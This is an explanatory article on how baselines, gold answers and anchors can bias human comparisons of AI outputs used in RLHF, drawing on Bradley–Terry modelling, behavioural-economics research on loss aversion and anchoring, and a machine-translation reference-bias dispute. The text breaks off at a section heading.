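# How baselines and anchors affect human comparisons of AI outputs

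## What a baseline does in a comparison of AI outputs

Developers of AI systems routinely ask people to judge what the systems produce. A judge reads two answers to a question, or listens to two recordings, and says which is better. Developers use these judgments to measure a system and often to train its next version. Nearly every judgment involves a baseline, which is an output that the judge compares others with. A baseline can be of any quality and come from any source, such as an expert, an older model, or the judge, who may have written it a minute earlier. People's judgments of one thing can change with what appears alongside it, an effect psychologists study as reference dependence and anchoring. The choice of baseline could therefore change which output wins, how consistently it wins, or both.

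### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a model on such verdicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model tuned to follow instructions.

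The model receives a prompt and generates two or more responses, and a judge chooses between them. Developers record the choice as a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the judge preferred. They train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of these pairs to score any response, with higher scores for the kinds of responses that judges chose. Then the policy (the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process.

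Ouyang and colleagues had human rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran that last step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. If a baseline biased the rankings, the bias carries over to responses that nobody judged.

Much of what the judge thought is lost when a comparison is used for training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Their labelers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the training loss used only which summary they preferred, so confident and hesitant choices counted the same. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, sampled 5,000 of those comparisons and found that labelers had called the winner "definitely" better in 30% of them and only "possibly" better in 26%.

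The data also doesn't record the other responses the judge saw. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. Each pair was recorded as though the judge had seen only those two responses. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives shown. One response is labeled "chosen" even when every response in the set is wrong.

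### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Readers can then take a positive score to mean "better than the average human summary", but the shift doesn't change any prediction.

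*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that the judge perceives the true gap plus a random error, which follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution. This treats a judge's inconsistent answers as noisy measurements of a fixed quantity. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated human error, because people also make mistakes on easy comparisons. They assumed that a person answers at random in 10% of comparisons, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

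The formula has no term for context, so each response gets one score, which is supposed to hold whether the response appeared beside an expert's answer or a poor draft. The extension to more than two options makes the same assumption, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose judges choose among one response from GPT-3.5, which tends to be concise, and three from GPT-4, which tend to be more informative. If 70% of judges prefer the informative style and don't mind which of the three they get, each GPT-4 response is chosen about 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 response 30% of the time, so the fitted reward model scores the less popular style higher. A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment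 as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a similar reversal in the trained policy. With two options in the data, the policy almost always produced the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it switched to the other original option. Xu and colleagues note that the flaw is not pronounced when judges see ordinary pairs, as they do for most reward models.

In both examples, the set of alternatives distorts the calculation while the judges' preferences stay the same. Seeing a baseline may also change what the judges prefer, which the formula can't represent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on six decades of behavioural research to argue that annotators often form a preference on the spot from whatever the situation makes salient, especially on questions of value. They accept that clear differences in quality probably rest on stable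 preferences. In an experiment reported in Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, participants' stated preferences between unfamiliar texts were secretly swapped, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This is evidence that such choices are malleable, but it doesn't show how far, or in which direction, a particular baseline would push them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further conditions for the formula, including that preferences form a consistent order and don't depend on the annotator. Real data violate both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. The choice of baseline might affect which attribute decides, such as length if the baseline is terse or accuracy if it is careless. A single score per response has to average over the two.

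### Where the baseline comes from and what the judge does with it

Baselines in this field come from four sources.

- A gold answer is an answer, usually by a human expert, that the evaluator treats as correct or exemplary. "Gold" is a status, and the quality can disappoint. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries by the Reddit posters themselves as references, and labelers preferred the output of a fairly small model trained on human feedback to those references 61% of the time. On a standard set of news articles, the labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.
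- Another model's output can serve as an anchor, a baseline held fixed across many comparisons. Evaluators then report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against it. The figure describes the pairing as much as the model: the largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time once GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.
- The current policy's own output is the usual comparison during training, when two samples from the same model face each other. This baseline moves as the model improves.
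- The judge's own attempt is a baseline that may exist only in the judge's head. Labelers for Stiennon and colleagues produced something close to it when they wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post.

The source of the baseline matters even if judges are perfectly fair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the losing answer in a pair may come from the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately bad generator or a human writer, and that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If every training pair sets a good answer against a terrible one, the reward model has no examples that show the difference between good and very good answers.

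An expert's answer can also be used in different ways in a comparison. It may be one of the two candidates, in which case it can win or lose, and the recorded preference reflects its quality. It may be a third item, shown as the standard while the judge chooses between two others. Then it can't win, and the resulting preference pair doesn't show that it was there. Or the baseline may be a draft for the judge to edit. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) treats a translator's corrections of machine output as preferences of this last kind. In an ordinary comparison, the judge chooses the better of two existing texts, whereas an editor starts with one text and is expected to turn it into a better one. The edited version is therefore preferred by construction, with no separate choice that could be checked.

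These roles also limit what an experimenter can hide. A comparison can be blind, meaning the judge isn't told which output is the baseline, only when the baseline is one of the candidates. Even then, the judge may recognise a human answer among machine answers by its style. A labelled reference can't be blinded because it is a gold answer that the judge sees and knows to be the standard. Blinding also fails when the baseline is a draft the judge is editing or the judge's own work, because the judge knows which text it is.

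### Bias and stability

A baseline can affect both the bias and the stability of judgments, which are easy to confuse. Bias is a systematic shift of judgments away from the quality they are meant to measure. Stability is low random variation, which we see when judges agree with each other or when the same judge gives the same answer twice.

People are often inconsistent when they compare AI outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of the same response pairs after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When the original verdict had been "slightly better", the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Labelers for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training data. Developers therefore have reason to look for ways to make judgments more consistent, and showing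 labelers a good answer is an obvious one to try.

Agreement rates depend on which outputs are compared, though. When the researchers on the summarisation project did the task themselves, they agreed about 65% of the time on two samples from a single policy and about 80% of the time on a supervised model's sample against the human reference. The second kind of pair is easier to judge, so the higher rate doesn't mean the researchers judged better. Consistent judgments can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person will give the same answers for months without measuring what the developer intended.

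Suppose output A has a true quality of 74 and output B has a true quality of 70. Judges perceive each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 10. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 14, while the true difference is 4, so a judge picks A about 61% of the time. Two judges agree, by both picking A or both picking B, about 52% of the time (0.61² + 0.39²).

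Now the judges receive a labelled reference to check against, which reduces the noise on each output to 4. But B happens to resemble the reference in wording or layout, which adds 8 points to how good B looks. Judges perceive B at 78 on average, 4 points ahead of A. They pick A only about 24% of the time, and agreement rises to about 64%.

| Condition (invented) | Noise on each output | Average perceived lead of A | Judge picks A | Two judges agree | Score gap, A minus B, in a Bradley–Terry fit |
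|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 10 | +4 | 61% | 52% | +0.45 |
| Labelled reference, B resembles it | 4 | −4 | 24% | 64% | −1.15 |
| Labelled reference, no resemblance | 4 | +4 | 76% | 64% | +1.15 |

The bottom row shows a reference that makes the judges more consistent without doing harm. Its agreement rate is the same as in the row above, where the reference reversed the result, so a developer who tracked only agreement could not tell the two cases apart.

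Adding judges makes the effect of a biased reference worse. Without a reference, a majority vote of three judges picks A about 66% of the time, up from 61% for one judge. With the biased reference, it picks A about 14% of the time, down from 24%, because voting reduces the noise that was the only reason A sometimes won. A reward model trained on these votes will have a larger score gap in the wrong direction.

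Real data don't include the true quality of each output, but there are signs that annotators' inconsistency is more than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing collections of human ratings. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the removed annotators had only been noisier than the rest, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Some of the movement may come from those annotators holding different views, so it is not a clean estimate of bias. Checking the reward model's accuracy is also a weak safeguard. Wu deliberately corrupted training labels and found that the reward signal could lose half its strength while standard pairwise accuracy hardly changed.

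So we need to ask the same three questions about each case. The first is what was fixed, which could be one reference for every judge, one model's answers across a whole benchmark, or only the instruction to compare. The second is what the judge knew about the baseline, including who made it and whether it was supposed to be right. The third is what independent measure of quality was available, such as a count of errors, a pass-or-fail test, or the verdict of other judges who never saw the baseline. In the invented example, quality is given as 74 and 70, but in a real experiment researchers have to measure it without relying on the judgments that the baseline may have affected.

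## Reference points and anchors in psychology experiments

For about fifty years, psychologists and economists have studied how one item changes people's judgment of another. They have found several distinct effects, some of which push judgments in opposite directions. For example, a number that people saw earlier tends to pull their estimates towards it, while a strong essay tends to lower the mark of the next one. Most of the experiments used quantities, jobs or household goods, and few used anything like the long written answers that AI models produce, so for AI comparisons the results are predictions that still need testing.

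### Reference dependence

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that people compare each option with a reference point, such as their current situation, and count the differences as gains or losses. This is called reference dependence. Losses have more impact than gains. Moving the reference point can turn a gain into a loss, so it can reverse a preference between two options that haven't changed. In standard economic theory, someone who prefers A to B should prefer it whatever their starting point.

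*Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) sets out in full a job-choice problem that shows a preference reversal. Participants imagined that their training job was ending and that they had to choose between jobs A and D. Everyone saw the same two jobs, but the training job came in two versions.

| Job | Contact with others | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Training job, version 1 | isolated for long stretches | 10 minutes |
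| Training job, version 2 | much pleasant social interaction | 80 minutes |
| Job A | limited contact | 20 minutes |
| Job D | moderately sociable | 60 minutes |

With version 1, 70% of participants chose job A, compared with 33% with version 2. People who start from version 1 gain company and lose time whichever job they take. The loss matters more to them than the gain, which favours A because its commute is only 10 minutes longer. People who start from version 2 gain time and lose company, which favours D because they lose less company with it.

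Participants couldn't keep the training job, so a wish to stay in it can't explain the reversal. The problem has the same structure as asking a judge to choose between two AI answers with a labelled reference in view. The judge can't choose the reference, but the reference may determine which differences between the answers look like shortfalls.

Other evidence comes from an experiment with real goods. Kahneman and colleagues gave some of 77 students a university coffee mug and asked at which prices they would sell it. The median lowest price they would accept was $7.12. A second group had no mug and chose, at each price, between receiving a mug and receiving the money. Their median valuation was $3.12. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, and the only difference was that the first group would have to give up a mug they already had.

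People seem to prefer keeping what they own even when they don't think more highly of it. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman, 56% of students who had received a pen preferred it to two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of students who hadn't received one. But the owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the other students had. This effect of ownership may therefore not apply to AI evaluation, where judges rate answers and have nothing to give up.

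### The loss-aversion rule

Economists usually write loss aversion as a rule with one parameter, λ (lambda), which is how many times more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. For each quality, take the difference d between the option and the reference point:

value of d = d, if d is zero or positive
value of d = λ × d, if d is negative

An option's total value is the sum of the values of its qualities. The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion* recounts that Tversky and Kahneman reported ratios of just over 2 to 1 in several experiments in 1991, and a year later estimated λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, at 2.25 from risky choices. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) gives an older example. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a lunch colleague a coin toss that would pay $200 or cost $100, and the colleague refused because losing $100 would affect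 him more than winning $200. Under this rule, his refusal implies a λ above 2. Some training methods for language models have since used a version of loss aversion.

Suppose a judge scores answers for clarity and completeness. Answer P scores 8 for clarity and 4 for completeness, while answer Q and the gold answer both score 6 on each. With λ = 2, P gains 2 for being clearer than the gold answer and loses 4 for being less complete, so its value is −2. Q matches the gold answer, so its value is 0. The judge therefore prefers Q, although P and Q both total 12 points.

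| Baseline (invented) | Clarity, completeness | Value of P (8, 4) | Value of Q (6, 6) | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 6, 6 | −2 | 0 | Q |
| Weak answer | 2, 2 | +8 | +8 | tie |
| Clear but thin answer | 8, 3 | +1 | −1 | P |
| Excellent answer | 10, 10 | −16 | −16 | tie |

Both answers beat the weak baseline on both qualities, so every point counts once and they tie. P scores higher against the clear but thin baseline, because Q now falls short of it on clarity.

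In the last row, the excellent answer beats P and Q on everything, so every point counts double for both and they remain tied. But if Q had one more point of completeness, it would lead P by 1 with the weak baseline and by 2 with the excellent one. In the Bradley–Terry model, those leads correspond to a 73% and an 88% chance of winning. A gold answer could therefore make judges more consistent without changing which answer they favour, as long as neither answer matches it on anything. Kahneman and colleagues make the general point that a difference between two options has more impact when people see it as a difference between two disadvantages than between two advantages.

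The ties in the table also depend on using straight lines. In the usual version of the theory, each further point of gain or loss matters a little less than the last, which would shift the second row towards Q, the more balanced answer.

### The dispute over loss aversion

If λ is 1, the gold answer has no effect and P and Q tie in every row. If λ is 1.3, P scores −0.6 against the gold answer and Q wins about 65% of the time. If λ is 2, Q wins 88% of the time. The result therefore depends a good deal on λ, and researchers disagree about how large λ is and whether a general λ exists at all.

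Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argued that the evidence doesn't support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains. Much of that evidence shows people preferring to keep what they have, but inertia would produce the same behaviour, since someone who owns a mug keeps it by doing nothing. They concluded that losses outweigh gains in some situations, but that in others the two count equally or gains count for more.

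Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied that loss aversion does depend on context but that this is a poor reason to reject it. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) replied with data from more than 17,000 people, who did show loss aversion, though it was weaker among those who knew more about the product. If the same holds for comparisons of AI outputs, a gold answer should affect specialists less than it affects crowd workers.

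Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021) suggested that part of the disagreement over whether losses affect feelings more than equal gains comes from the reference point. They asked how people felt about a reference outcome and about changes for better and worse. A change for the worse affected feelings more than an equal change for the better when the reference outcome was pleasant, and less when it was painful. If this applies to AI outputs, judges would mostly notice shortfalls from a good baseline and improvements on a bad one.

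Loss aversion also varies widely between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2022), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, gave choices with real money at stake to three representative US samples, 3,000 people in all, and found that around half were tolerant of losses. An average λ of 2 could therefore describe few individual judges.

Gal and Rucker's objection is strongest against the mug experiments and other cases where one option is to do nothing. It is weaker against the job problem, where both options were new. The prediction for AI comparisons requires only that people give extra weight to the quality on which both answers fall short of the reference, and the job problem is direct evidence of that. But this evidence comes from one hypothetical choice about jobs, and it doesn't show that λ is 2 for clarity and completeness.

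### Anchoring

Anchoring concerns estimates rather than gains and losses. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10 and 45 among people who got 65. A 55-point difference in the starting number therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% as much. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

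People can also supply the starting number themselves. In one experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) and 512 for those who saw them in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The usual explanation is that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. A judge who forms an impression from the opening lines of an answer may similarly adjust it too little after reading the rest.

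Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested anchoring in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. They asked four questions, each with a number that was clearly too high or too low. The effect appeared in every sample on every question. On each question, the standardised difference between the high and low groups (the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of answers) exceeded 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large. It ranged from 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born daily in the United States.

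The researchers presented these starting numbers as information about the quantity, though, instead of taking them from a wheel, so someone who didn't know the height of Everest could reasonably use them. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, suggests that this difference matters. It reports a pooled effect of 0.825, but a reduced or absent effect when the number is random or comes from a different scale. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), a number that participants could see was random had no effect on how much they valued goods.

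A baseline in an AI comparison answers the same question as the output being judged, and the judge may have good reason to think it correct. Anchoring studies that use random numbers, such as the result of spinning a wheel, are therefore less relevant here than studies that use informative ones. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchoring was stronger when the numbers were more extreme and weaker when they were less informative. People who felt they knew more about the subject also showed less anchoring.

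Anchoring experiments have given less consistent results on questions of taste than on questions of fact. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) also describes earlier findings on preferences as inconsistent. Judging an AI answer involves both questions of fact, such as whether a date is right, and questions closer to taste, such as whether the tone suits the reader.

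Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found no dependable way to measure how susceptible a given person is to anchoring. Developers may therefore be unable to identify and exclude the judges who are most prone to it.

### When judgments move away from the baseline

In a contrast effect, an item looks worse near something good, or better near something bad. Schwarz and Bless (1992), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, describe the basic finding that people's ratings of moderate items move away from their ratings of extreme ones. Hales and Tokar (1975) found the effect in essay grading, where markers gave the same answers lower grades after good answers than after poor ones.

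An excellent baseline could raise the score of the next output through anchoring or lower it through contrast. The psychologist Thomas Mussweiler argued that the direction depends on whether people look for similarities or differences. Someone who tests whether an item is similar to the standard recalls facts that make it look similar, which moves the judgment towards the standard. Testing for difference has the opposite effect. He called this the selective accessibility model, because the comparison makes only some of a person's knowledge easy to recall.

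Mussweiler's *'Seek and ye shall find'* (2001) used a preliminary task to lead some participants to focus on similarities and others on differences. When participants later compared themselves with another person, those focused on similarities shifted their view of themselves towards that person, and those focused on differences shifted theirs away. Both groups compared themselves with the same kind of standard, so the difference came from how they made the comparison.

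In Mussweiler's account, people look for similarities unless the standard is plainly different from the item. A moderately good baseline should therefore raise judgments of the item, and an outstanding one should lower them. But in a doctoral dissertation on judgments of faces, Barker found that sorting standards into "moderate" and "extreme" can be misleading, because the mixture of pull toward the standard and push away from it varies from one item to another. The mixture also changed depending on whether people focused on similarities or differences, as Mussweiler would expect.

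Schwarz and Bless proposed that the effect of an earlier item depends on whether people treat it as part of what they are judging. In one of their experiments, German students who had thought about a politician caught in a scandal rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, but rated other individual politicians as more trustworthy. The disgraced politician lowers the average of the group because he belongs to it, but when people judge another individual, he is only a comparison and makes that person look better. By the same reasoning, a bad sample from a model could lower a judge's opinion of the model while raising the score of the next answer.

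Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Mussweiler and Fritz Strack also applied the selective accessibility model to numbers, but Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings. The results of the metastudy of 1,968 people fit better with the older idea that people start from the number and adjust, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from the starting number. Because the effect is much better established than any explanation of it, it is hard to predict what happens when people see a page of text beforehand instead of a number.

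### Direction of comparison

"A is like B" and "B is like A" ought to mean the same thing, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people treat them differently. He divided the features of two items into those they share, those only A has and those only B has. The similarity of A to B is then:

θ × (shared features) − α × (features only A has) − β × (features only B has)

The weights θ, α and β are positive. A is the subject of the comparison, and B is the item people compare it with. Tversky proposed that people focus on the subject, so α is larger than β, and features unique to A reduce similarity more than features unique to B. His participants rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. They knew more about China, so it had more unique features, and these reduced similarity more when China was the subject.

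The rating experiment hasn't held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated a later version of it in many samples and found almost no asymmetry.

Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) studied how people choose between two items, a task similar to comparing AI outputs. Participants read descriptions of the items one after the other. In some pairs the items had the same bad features and different good ones, and in others they had the same good features and different bad ones. People tended to prefer the second item when the unique features were good and the first when they were bad. The explanation is that people check the second item's features against what they remember of the first, so they notice what is new in the second and pay less attention to what only the first had.

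Suppose a unique feature counts for 1 point in the subject of a comparison and half a point in the other item. If each item has two merits that the other lacks, the subject wins by 2 to 1, but if each has two unique flaws instead, the subject loses by −2 to −1. The items are equally good in both cases, so the direction of comparison alone decides the result. It favors the subject when the differences are merits and the other item when they are flaws. This effect differs from a simple preference for whichever item comes second, and averaging over merits and flaws could hide it.

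### Joint and separate evaluation

The effects so far concern what people see beside an item, but Hsee (1996) also tested items shown alone. He described two second-hand music dictionaries, one like new with 10,000 entries and the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the like-new one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the like-new one and $27 for the torn one.

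Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. The cover therefore has more influence than it deserves in separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people can see that one dictionary has twice as many entries as the other, and they give that difference the weight they think it should have. Hsee attributed the change between the two settings to evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge a quality on its own.

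In a related 1998 experiment, Hsee had people consider only one of two gifts from a friend, a $45 scarf or a $55 coat. Those who considered the scarf thought the friend more generous. The scarf was expensive for a scarf, and the coat was cheap for a coat. Klein and colleagues clearly reproduced this result in *Many Labs 2*, unlike the similarity ratings. The result shows that people who see no baseline may supply one from memory, in this case the usual price of a scarf or coat. An AI judge might also still have a reference point after its baseline is removed.

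Joint evaluation isn't always better. Someone who buys a dictionary will probably use it without the other one beside it, and may find the torn cover more annoying than expected. But for qualities such as completeness, a baseline gives judges information they'd otherwise lack, because it can show them what an answer left out. Of the effects described here, this is the clearest case in which a baseline could make judgments more accurate.

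### Preferences formed during the comparison

All of this is hard to square with the idea that a judge has a preference between two answers before anyone asks. It fits better with the argument of Ghafouri and colleagues that annotators often construct their preferences while answering. A standard example from psychology is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but put a higher number on B. The researchers divide annotations into four kinds:

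- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference may change when the context does.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task, for example when someone misreads the instructions.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, which should survive repetition and rewording.

The researchers' evidence comes mainly from two existing collections of human ratings. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Based on their own reading of each exchange, the researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They looked only at inconsistent cases, so the figures don't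 measure how common either kind is among annotations in general.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. Random inconsistency would tend to cancel out in an average over about 90 people, so the 15-point gap suggests that the wording shifted ratings in one direction. For a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which people had little reason to find harmful, both averages were 6.2.

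The only new data come from a survey of 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. The researchers report that only about 13% of participants changed any rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. They describe the survey as small and supplementary, and it provides only weak evidence.

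None of these tests varied a baseline, so they only make it more plausible that one would change the ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that picking A in 75% of contexts can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. They see a problem when the annotator's choice tracks a feature of the task that the model shouldn't learn. A preference that depends on a gold answer might belong in either group. It carries useful information about quality if the gold answer reminds judges that completeness matters. But if the gold answer makes them favour answers with the same layout, the reward model learns to prefer that layout.

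### Predictions for AI outputs

These mechanisms predict different results for the same pair of outputs, so an experiment could in principle tell them apart.

| Mechanism | Prediction for comparisons of AI outputs | What people judged in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reference dependence with loss aversion | A labelled gold answer favours an output that matches it over one that is better in one respect and worse in another. A different gold answer can reverse the choice. | Job descriptions, mugs, pens, gambles |
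| Anchoring | An output's score moves towards a score or level of quality that the judge saw first. | Numerical facts, prices of goods |
| Contrast | The same output gets a lower score beside a strong baseline and a higher one beside a weak baseline. | Themselves, faces, politicians, essay answers |
| Direction of comparison | Asking whether the new output is better than the baseline gives extra weight to what only the new output contains. This helps it if the differences are merits and hurts it if they are flaws. | Countries, lists of features |
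| Joint instead of separate evaluation | Adding a baseline gives more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as completeness, and less to obvious blemishes. | Dictionaries, gifts |

Anchoring and contrast mainly affect scores. If a gold answer raises or lowers both candidates' scores by 10 points, the choice between them and the preference pair stay the same. The choice can change only if the gold answer affects one candidate's score more than the other's, perhaps because that candidate resembles the gold answer. Reference dependence can reverse a choice even when neither candidate resembles the gold answer in style, because it changes how much each quality counts.

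The instructions given to judges may affect scores as much as the baseline does. On Mussweiler's account, judges asked to check that an output agrees with the reference should move their scores towards it, while judges asked to list differences from the reference should move their scores away. Developers who use the same reference with different guidelines could therefore get opposite biases.

An ordinary blind comparison is the hardest case to predict, because the judge might use the first output, the better output, or an answer they already had in mind as the reference point. Randomising the order spreads any effect of position across both outputs, but it doesn't remove the effect of a reference point the judge already had.

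Only the essay marking and the chatbot ratings involved people judging written answers, and neither tested how judges choose between two answers with a third in view. An experiment would separate these mechanisms if it kept two outputs fixed, changed only the baseline, and compared the judges' choices with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the baseline.

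## Translation judges who were shown a human reference translation

Machine translation researchers have run a similar experiment and disagree about what it found. For years, evaluations often used judges who read only the target language and scored a machine's output against a reference, a human translation of the same text that served as a labelled gold answer. Most sentences have many good translations, so a judge who has just read one may mark an output down for using another.

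### One set of outputs, four references

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had 25 judges score the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences into English. The judges rated how much of the meaning each translation expressed, from 1 to 5. Five of them could read Chinese and compared each translation with the Chinese source. The other 20 were native English speakers who saw no Chinese. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw references by a different team of professional translators.

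Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences where the output resembled some references much more than others, which made any bias more likely to appear. One output read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Judges who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while those who saw "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. It is hard to blame the judges for the low score, because they were asked how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, and the output and the second reference do mean different things to someone who can't check the Chinese.

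Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of judges who shared a reference had an average kappa of 0.197, and pairs with different references had 0.163. The confidence intervals didn't overlap. The four groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases judges and recommended showing them the source instead.

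Judgments were only slightly more consistent when judges shared a reference translation. Judges who worked from the source text had a kappa of 0.190, almost as high as the kappa for judges who shared a reference.

### The reanalysis

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, went back to the released data and code and found mistakes in the confidence intervals. The method resembled the bootstrap, which estimates how much an average would vary if researchers repeated the study. A standard bootstrap draws a new sample from the data, of the same size and with replacement, so that one item can appear several times. It computes the average, repeats this about 1,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% or 99% of the results. The original code departed from this in four ways:

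- The intervals labelled 99% covered a much smaller share of the resampled averages.
- The code drew only 50 samples.
- Each sample contained 20 pairs of judges, although there were 40 pairs with the same reference and 150 with different ones.
- The code sampled without replacement.

Ma and colleagues found that correcting the first mistake was enough to make the two intervals overlap, even at the looser 95% level. The intervals still overlapped after all four corrections. The researchers also compared the kappas of individual pairs. A same-reference pair differed significantly from a different-reference pair in 13% of comparisons, but pairs within either set differed from each other almost as often, in 12%.

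This removes the statistical support for a strong bias, but it isn't evidence that there was no bias. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is significant. The 190 pairs also come from only 20 people, so they are far from independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than either analysis allowed for.

Ma and colleagues also objected that a group's average may be low because its judges are strict. Within one group, where everyone had the same reference, the judges' personal averages spanned 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages.

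That comparison isn't quite fair, because averages over five people should vary less than individuals do. Given the spreads that Ma and colleagues report, the averages of four randomly formed groups of five would typically span about 0.3 points. The observed span was 0.76, more than double that, so the references may well have shifted the scores.

Even so, a shift in average scores doesn't show that judges favoured outputs that resembled their reference. A longer or more detailed reference could make every output look incomplete and lower all the scores together. If anything, the data suggest that judges didn't favour similar outputs, because the fourth group gave the highest scores even though the outputs were least similar to its reference. Similarity here was measured by BLEU, an automatic metric that scores an output by the word sequences it shares with a reference. Four groups are too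 few to settle the matter.

### Replacing the reference with a post-edit

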